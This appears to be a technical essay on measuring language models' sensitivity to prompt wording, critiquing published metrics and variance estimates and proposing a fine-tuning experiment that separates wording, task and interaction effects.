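| Training method | Average | Worst template | Best template | Variance over solvable items |
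|---|---|---|---|---|
| All templates shuffled | 54.8 | 44.1 | 63.7 | 0.124 |
| Prompt-TIES | 54.1 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 0.056 |

Using the smaller Llama model, Sadrieh also inspected the six items from one dataset on which the shuffled run varied most. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four of them. This adds little evidence, because almost any other model would look steadier on items chosen that way.

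Sadrieh prefers to score generated text, arguing that forced choice can hide sensitivity to wording. The shuffled runs support that claim only for the differences between template averages.

| Model | Best minus worst template, generated | Best minus worst template, forced choice | Variance over solvable items, generated | Variance over solvable items, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 31.4 | 16.5 | 0.114 | 0.165 |
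| Llama3.1-8B | 22.0 | 19.2 | 0.031 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.6 | 11.3 | 0.124 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.3 | 7.0 | 0.033 | 0.057 |

Forced choice narrowed the range between templates for all four models but increased the variance on single items for three of them. Part of that increase may come from the scale, since Rouge-L gives partial credit and forced choice does not. A floor on scores seems a more likely explanation for Qwen3-8B's narrow range than the ceiling to which Sadrieh attributes it, because the model averaged only 50 per cent and guessing would get about 42 per cent on this mix of tasks.

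Sadrieh's best-known figure is probably the 54 per cent of brittleness on single items that is not explained by some templates being better than others. It is calculated from two ranges. The item range is the difference between the best and worst template on one item, averaged over items. The dataset range is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores, and it can never exceed the item range.

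> unexplained fraction = 1 − dataset range / item range

If one template were best on every item and another always worst, the ranges would be equal and the fraction would be 0. For the model with five wordings that all score 80 per cent, the fraction is 1. Averaged over models, it ranges from 0.15 on HellaSwag, where a few templates do badly on nearly every item, to about 0.76 on WiC, a test of word meanings.

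This fraction might be pushed up without any deeper cause because most answers are short, which makes their scores close to all-or-nothing, and because some datasets have many more templates than others. All-or-nothing scores alone are not enough to raise it, since the two ranges match whenever the templates rank in the same order on every item, however many templates there are.

When chance affects which items a template gets right, the fraction depends on the number of templates. If two templates are right on 80 and 60 per cent of the items, independently of each other, the dataset range is 0.20, exactly one template is right on 44 per cent of items, and the fraction is 55 per cent. Adding templates whose accuracy lies between those two raises the fraction to 76 per cent with five templates in all and 80 per cent with fifteen, although the best and worst templates stay the same.

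Templates drawn at random behave differently, because a new one is sometimes the best or worst so far and so also widens the dataset range. If templates average 70 per cent with a true spread of 5 points, the fraction falls from about 87 per cent with two templates to 83 per cent with fifteen. If they average 95 per cent with a spread of 1 point, it rises from about 88 per cent to 94 per cent. The fraction therefore depends on the number of templates, although more templates do not always raise it, and comparing it between datasets with 5 and 15 templates is unsafe.

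Across Sadrieh's 11 datasets, the correlation between the number of templates and the fraction is about 0.5. The three versions of ANLI, an inference benchmark, use the same 15 templates, and counting them as one dataset lowers the correlation to about 0.3. CB, another inference dataset, also has 15 templates, but its fraction is only 34 per cent. It contains just 56 items, so chance alone can separate the template averages by several points, which widens the dataset range and lowers the fraction.

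The 54 per cent is also not a share of variance, although Sadrieh's abstract describes it as accounting for that much of the "per-example variability". With the two templates at 80 and 60 per cent, the fixed difference between them explains only 9 per cent of the per-item variance. That leaves 91 per cent unexplained, whereas the ratio of ranges gives 55 per cent. The fraction also doesn't show how much variation there is, since it would be the same whether the wording mattered on one item in twenty or one in two. Sadrieh calculated it over all the test templates, and only 8 of ANLI's 15 share the same answer words, so some of the variation reflects answer format. The broad conclusion, that averages hide much of the variation on single items, seems right to me, but I would put little weight on the particular number.

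A measure based on probabilities avoids the all-or-nothing problem. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses the difference in the log probability of the correct next token between two prompts with the same meaning. A shift in probability from 0.52 to 0.48 then counts as small, even if it reverses the answer. But the measure also treats a shift from 0.0001 to 0.001 as large, even though the answer is wrong both times.

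### Uncertainty over items and over wordings

Choi and Sadrieh both estimate uncertainty by resampling the test items while keeping the wordings fixed. The resulting interval shows how much the results might vary with other items under the same wordings. It doesn't cover other wordings, so it can't show whether a model is robust to rewording.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and wordings as two samples, each with its own error. Leaving out the terms for temperature, choice of model and repeated calls, the variance of an average score is

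> item variance / *N* + wording variance / *K* + item-by-wording variance / (*N* × *K*)

Adding test items shrinks the first and last terms but does not change the middle one. An interval that ignores wording therefore becomes more misleading as the test grows, because it narrows around a value specific to the chosen wording. Messing's simulations show this effect.

If the spread is 5 points over ten wordings, the standard error of the mean from wording alone is 5 / √10, or about 1.6 points, however many items the test has. The 95 per cent interval extends about 3.6 points either side of the mean. With three wordings and the same spread, it would extend more than 12 points. A measured spread of 5 over ten wordings is compatible with a true spread of about 3.4 to 9.1, so showing that one model's spread is half another's takes more wordings than most studies use.

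The same arithmetic helps explain why rankings change with the prompt. Suppose one model is on average 2 points better than another, and each model's score varies independently across wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points. A test with one wording will rank them in the wrong order about 39 per cent of the time, and a test with ten wordings about 19 per cent of the time.

The last term in the formula connects the spread to the variation on single items. Even if no wording were better than another in general, each would do better on some items and worse on others by chance, so a finite test would show a spread. If any two wordings differed in correctness on 15 per cent of 600 items, the expected spread from chance alone would be about 1.1 points. Most of the ESCI spreads are between 0.8 and 1.7 points, so much of that spread may be due to chance.

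The share of variance due to wording depends on the test. In Messing's example from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four prompts, and the terms involving prompts made up 2.7 per cent of the variance. That share is small partly because the study used about 200 questions, too few to estimate an average precisely. At 85 per cent accuracy, the standard error from the sample of questions is about 2.5 points with 200 questions. With 10,000 questions it would be under 0.4, and a one-point difference between wordings would no longer be negligible.

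All of this treats the wordings as a random sample, but there is no list of possible wordings to sample from. Messing requires at least that the variants keep the task, content, answer format and scoring the same. One language model generated Choi's paraphrases and one person screened them, so the results extend at best to other wordings produced that way. Users who type in a hurry or add irrelevant background may well word their instructions quite differently.

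If the model samples its answers at random instead of always choosing the most probable text, the same prompt can also produce different scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that the choice of prompt explained 4 per cent of the variation in the number of ideas a model produced, while repeated runs of the same model explained 34 per cent. A researcher who collected only one answer per prompt would have counted some of that noise as an effect of wording. Researchers can subtract the noise if they run each wording several times.

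## An experiment that separates wording from task

Sun and colleagues compared familiar instructions with new ones, but the models' developers had already determined which instructions were familiar. A researcher who tunes the model can choose them and vary the choice between copies of the model. The design below does this to measure the task effect, the wording effect and their interaction in one experiment. It is an illustration, with sizes chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

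### Four copies of one model

The researcher needs 12 tasks with the same answer format and instructions general enough to suit all of them. Sorting texts into two categories works well. One task might be to sort news stories into sport and politics, and another to sort customers' emails into refunds and deliveries. Each item lists its two categories as A and B, and the model answers with a letter. The instructions can then be as general as these:

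> Which of the two categories below fits the text? Answer A or B.

> I'm putting these texts into two folders, described below. Should this one go in folder A or folder B?

The experiment has three steps.

1. Divide the 12 tasks at random into two groups of six, keeping close relatives together, and divide six wordings at random into two sets of three.
2. Make four copies of one base model and tune each copy on one task group with one wording set, so that the four copies cover all four pairings.
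3. Test every copy on all 12 tasks under all six wordings, with 200 held-out items per task.

Each copy produces 12 × 6 × 200 = 14,400 answers, so the four copies produce 57,600 in total. The table shows how new each part of the test is to each copy.

| Tested on | Copy 1, tuned on group 1 with set 1 | Copy 2, tuned on group 1 with set 2 | Copy 3, tuned on group 2 with set 1 | Copy 4, tuned on group 2 with set 2 |
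|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, set 1 | both seen | only wording new | only task new | both new |
| Group 1, set 2 | only wording new | both seen | both new | only task new |
| Group 2, set 1 | only task new | both new | both seen | only wording new |
| Group 2, set 2 | both new | only task new | only wording new | both seen |

Every row contains each of the four conditions once, so each of the 72 combinations of task and wording counts once towards the average for every condition. A hard task or a confusing wording lowers all four averages by the same amount, and this effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one average from another. Every column also contains each condition once, so a copy that happened to train badly doesn't distort the comparison either.

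*TRAP* (2026) sets out the same reasoning for memorisation. The effect of training on a particular text is the text's expected likelihood under models trained with it minus its expected likelihood under models trained without it. The subtraction removes whatever the models would have learned about the text from the rest of the data.

### Calculating the three effects

With the scores averaged over the four copies, the formulas are:

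> wording effect = both seen − only wording new
>
> task effect = both seen − only task new
>
> interaction = only wording new + only task new − both seen − both new

Suppose the experiment gave these percentages of correct answers, which are invented.

| Tested on | Both seen | Only wording new | Only task new | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, set 1 | 89 | 83 | 81 | 70 |
| Group 1, set 2 | 81 | 79 | 71 | 68 |
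| Group 2, set 1 | 80 | 72 | 70 | 61 |
| Group 2, set 2 | 70 | 70 | 62 | 57 |
| Average | 80 | 76 | 71 | 64 |

The wording effect is 80 − 76 = 4 points, the task effect is 80 − 71 = 9 points, and the interaction is 76 + 71 − 80 − 64 = 3 points. They add up to the 16-point difference between the first average (80) and the last (64).

A researcher who had trained only one copy would have got a very different answer. Copy 1 scored 89 with both seen, 79 with only the wording new and 70 with only the task new, which gives a wording effect of 10 points and a task effect of 19. Copy 4 scored 70, 72 and 71 in the same conditions, so new wordings and new tasks both seem to have helped it slightly. In these figures the tasks in group 2 are harder and the wordings in set 2 are worse. Copy 1 trained on the easy material and met the hard material as new, while copy 4 did the reverse. (Both copies give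 the correct interaction of 3, but only because the difficulties of task and wording simply add up here. If a wording confused the model on one group of tasks and not the other, a single copy would get the interaction wrong too.)

Differences in difficulty cancel only if scores are well away from both chance and 100 per cent. A task on which every copy scores 99 per cent, or no better than chance, will show hardly any effect, so a small pilot should be used to exclude such tasks.

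The number of answers also makes the result look more precise than it is. Each condition has 14,400 answers, but they come from 2,400 items and only six wordings. If the wording effect had a standard deviation of 3 points across the six wordings, the 95 per cent interval around the average effect of 4 points would run from about 0.9 to 7.1, even with unlimited items.

### What could still go wrong

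The design assumes that all six wordings state the same task, so two people who don't know what the experiment is meant to show should check every wording with every task. They might find problems like one from Sadrieh's screening of templates, where a template asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for and expected the answer "other location". Nobody could have worked out that label from the prompt, so a wrong answer would not be evidence of sensitivity to wording. It would also help to have people answer a few dozen items under each wording. If they agree with the stored labels less often under one wording, it has probably changed the task.

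The two sets of wordings must also differ enough that a copy tested on supposedly new wording is not given near-duplicates of the instructions it was trained on. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of how individual documents affect the open model OLMo 2, screened the model's training data for verbatim overlaps of more than 40 words. Many instructions are shorter than that, so a limit of five or six consecutive words would make more sense here, together with a search for items and instructions that match in meaning.

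Such a search probably won't cover all of the base model's pretraining data. All four copies share that data, so it can't favour one condition over another, but it can make the effects look smaller. If a wording appeared thousands of times in pretraining, it isn't really new to any of the copies.

Every copy of the model should train on the same number of examples, spread evenly over its tasks and wordings. With 3,000 training items per task, a copy would get 18,000 examples, or 1,000 for each combination of task and wording. The order of the examples matters too. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted marker texts in training data for rewriting emails and measured how strongly models memorised them. Memorisation increased with the number of repetitions until it levelled off, and Qwen3-1.7B memorised a marker more strongly when the same number of repetitions came later in training. A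 wording concentrated near the end of tuning might likewise be more familiar to the model than the others.

Copies tuned on the same task group should get the same items in the same order, so that only the instructions differ. The OLMo 2 researchers did something similar when they reconstructed the order of the official training data and replaced only the chunks where they inserted their own documents. Their results also show why comparing a model before and after tuning isn't enough. Scientific papers they had never inserted became more predictable by 0.042 units of log probability per token, which was more than the effect of 0.023 they measured for the papers they had inserted. Training on related material can evidently matter more than training on the text itself, and the same could be true of related instructions.

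Results from a single set of four copies would also depend partly on luck. *TRAP* notes that one pair of models gives a noisy estimate, because it reflects chance in both the division of the data and the training. Choi trained three versions of each model, with different starting values and batch orders but the same training examples. It would be better to redraw the task groups, wording sets and training items each time. Three rounds would take 12 tuning runs and produce 172,800 answers, which is feasible for small models. Sadrieh's multi-template runs, on models of about a billion parameters or fewer, took six to ten hours each on one high-end graphics processor and used far more data than this design needs.

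Before seeing any results, the researcher should decide on the analysis, including the main measure, the scoring method, the treatment of invalid answers and the rule for excluding a task. With 12 tasks, six wordings and more than one way of scoring, some subset of the data will probably show a gap by chance. Choi fixed the training and test instructions before evaluating any model on them, which prevents a researcher from picking wordings based on the results they give. The plan should also include an instruction with a different correct answer, such as choosing the category that does not fit, to check that the copies' answers depend on the instruction.

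### When each task needs its own instructions

General instructions make the full design possible, but they may understate the effect of wording, because a model depends little on the instruction when the item already makes the task obvious. A researcher may therefore prefer instructions that name the task, such as "Is this story about sport or politics?"

The condition in which only the task is new then becomes impossible, and two comparisons remain:

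> both seen − only wording new = wording effect
>
> only wording new − both new = task effect + interaction

With the invented figures, the second comparison gives 76 − 64 = 12 points. The researcher could not tell that 9 of these came from the task and 3 from the interaction. For someone who always writes their own instructions, the 12 points are still the useful figure, because they measure how much training the model on the task helps.

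Two copies of the model are enough to measure the wording effect alone. The researcher writes six instructions for each of the 12 tasks, then tunes both copies on all 12 tasks, using three of each task's instructions for one copy and the remaining three for the other. Each instruction is then in one copy's training data but not the other's, and the test needs 28,800 answers instead of 57,600. Choi's product-search experiment, with one task and two training instructions, was close to the smallest possible version of this design.

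An ideal experiment would run both designs on the same tasks. The design with general instructions would show whether task and wording interact, and the design with specific instructions would give a more realistic estimate of the wording effect.

### Testing models that someone else has tuned

Many researchers can't tune a base model from scratch, or want to study an existing model. The conclusions they can draw depend on how much they know about the model's tuning and how much of it they control.

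| What the researcher has | What a test can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A model with public tuning data | The gap between wordings that are in the data and wordings that are not | Whether the wordings in the data were easier to begin with |
| A released checkpoint, tuned further on known wordings | The effect of adding those wordings | Whether earlier tuning already included the "new" ones |
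| A closed model and newly written wordings | The spread and worst score over those wordings | The gap, the task effect and the interaction |

Public tuning data are the best evidence of what a model has seen. But the developers may have chosen those instructions because they worked well, so a gap in performance between seen and unseen instructions may partly reflect the instructions' quality. A second model, tuned on the same tasks with different instructions, would help test this. If each model does better with its own instructions, their quality can't be the reason.

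Further tuning gives stronger causal evidence because the researcher decides which copy gets which wording and can rotate the wordings across copies. But the result applies only to the added training. If a supposedly new instruction was common in the earlier tuning data, the measured effect will be too small. Researchers can mostly avoid this by starting from a checkpoint whose earlier tuning data are public.

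A closed model is clearly the least suitable for this experiment. An instruction written after the model's release can't be in its training data word for word, so the researcher can be fairly sure the wording is new. But the researcher has no wording known to be in the training data, and so can't calculate the gap in performance between old and new wordings.

### A paraphrase test with unknown exposure

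The same difficulty arises with models whose weights are public but whose tuning data are not. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined the weights of two such models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length but often fails to follow instructions about format, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which follows instructions better. To check whether the merged model had merely adapted to particular phrasings, they had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each of 200 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase.

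| Score | Reasoning model | Instruction-following model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 57.86 | 65.71 | 61.29 |
| Paraphrases | 50.85 | 64.16 | 61.81 |
| Ratio of paraphrases to originals | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the merged model's gains do not come from overfitting to specific phrasings. The table supports this for the effect of merging, since the merged model beat the reasoning model by 3.4 points on the original prompts and by 11.0 on the paraphrases.

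Whether the ratio of 1.01 shows that the merged model is robust to new wording depends on whether its two parent models had trained on IFEval prompts. If they had, a ratio near 1 would mean that familiarity gave the merged model no advantage, which would be impressive. If they had not, all the wordings were new, and the ratio only compares one unseen wording with three others. IFEval appeared in 2023, so either is possible.

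The reasoning model's ratio of 0.88 is just as ambiguous. The model may have depended on having seen the original prompts, or it may respond erratically to any change of wording. Faulty paraphrases are an unlikely explanation, because the same paraphrases lowered the instruction-following model's score by only about 1.5 points.

Huang and colleagues also used IFEval in the merging itself. They decided how much each part of the instruction-following model should contribute using 365 examples based on prompts from the benchmark, which has 541. If the 365 examples all came from different prompts, those prompts included at least 24 of the 200 test prompts, and would include about 135 if chosen at random. The overlap probably made little difference, because the merged model scored 62.9 on the whole of IFEval when the examples came from another benchmark, compared with 63.2 when they came from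 IFEval.

A ratio of 1.01 could also easily be due to chance, since it represents a gain of half a point, or about one prompt in 200. If two versions of a prompt led to different outcomes a fifth of the time, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The reasoning model's loss of 7 points would still be hard to explain by chance, but the merged model's true change could be a loss of 4 points or a gain of 5.

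IFEval prompts also don't separate the instruction from the item. For example, a paraphrase of a request for lowercase song lyrics about a social problem may reword the subject of the song as well as the rule about capitals. To measure a gap with this benchmark, the researchers could tune two copies of a model on the same types of rule, using a different half of the phrasings for each, and test both copies on new requests.

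### Do small experiments apply to production models?

The experiment tunes four copies of a model on six tasks each, whereas developers train commercial models on an enormous variety of instructions and then use reinforcement learning. Dependence on wording could be a by-product of narrow tuning that disappears in commercial models, in which case the experiment would measure a problem they don't have.

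Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this view in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They found that training with fixed instruction templates caused much of the apparent failure of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, to generalise as well as reinforcement learning. Models trained with varied prompts generalised well to unseen versions of the instructions. A wording effect of 4 points after training on three wordings might therefore be close to zero after training on three hundred.

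A researcher could test that prediction by repeating the experiment with 1, 3, 30 and 300 wordings per task, keeping the total amount of training the same. If the gap shrinks towards zero, the objection is probably right about variety, but if it levels off at 2 points, variety alone is not enough to close it.

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't remove the dependence on prompt wording. Aissi and colleagues used it to train agents, and those trained on a single prompt still overfitted to that prompt. Lin and colleagues report that supervised tuning with varied prompts and worked-out reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks. Some of the difference attributed to the training method may therefore come from the variety of prompts. Neither study resembles commercial reinforcement learning, though, which covers many kinds of task and usually follows extensive supervised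 tuning. Sadrieh's comparison doesn't cover this case either, since it includes no reinforcement learning and no model above 8 billion parameters.

Controlled experiments can also be large. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* used an official OLMo 2 training run as the control and trained only the altered version. This was possible because the developer, AI2, had released the run and its data order could be reconstructed. In principle, one could use the same method to replace the wording of selected instructions in a full tuning stage and leave everything else unchanged.

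Companies that keep their data secret could measure the gap in their own models without a second run. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) uses random assignment to estimate how giving a document extra weight in training affects memorisation, and recommends that developers hold out random splits of their data for such purposes. A developer with 1,000 tasks and ten instructions for each could withhold two of each task's instructions from training at random. The withheld instructions would be as difficult as the others on average, so the difference in scores on new items would estimate the gap. If scores varied between the wordings of a task with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95 per cent interval would extend about a quarter of a point either side. A large production run would give a far more precise estimate than four small copies could.

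The developer would have to keep the withheld instructions out of every later stage of training, including reinforcement learning. Even then, the estimate would cover only instructions like the developer's own, and users' requests may be quite different. Researchers outside the company can't run this test. They can use small experiments to learn which kinds of training make a model depend on familiar wording, but not to measure how large the gap is in a particular commercial model.
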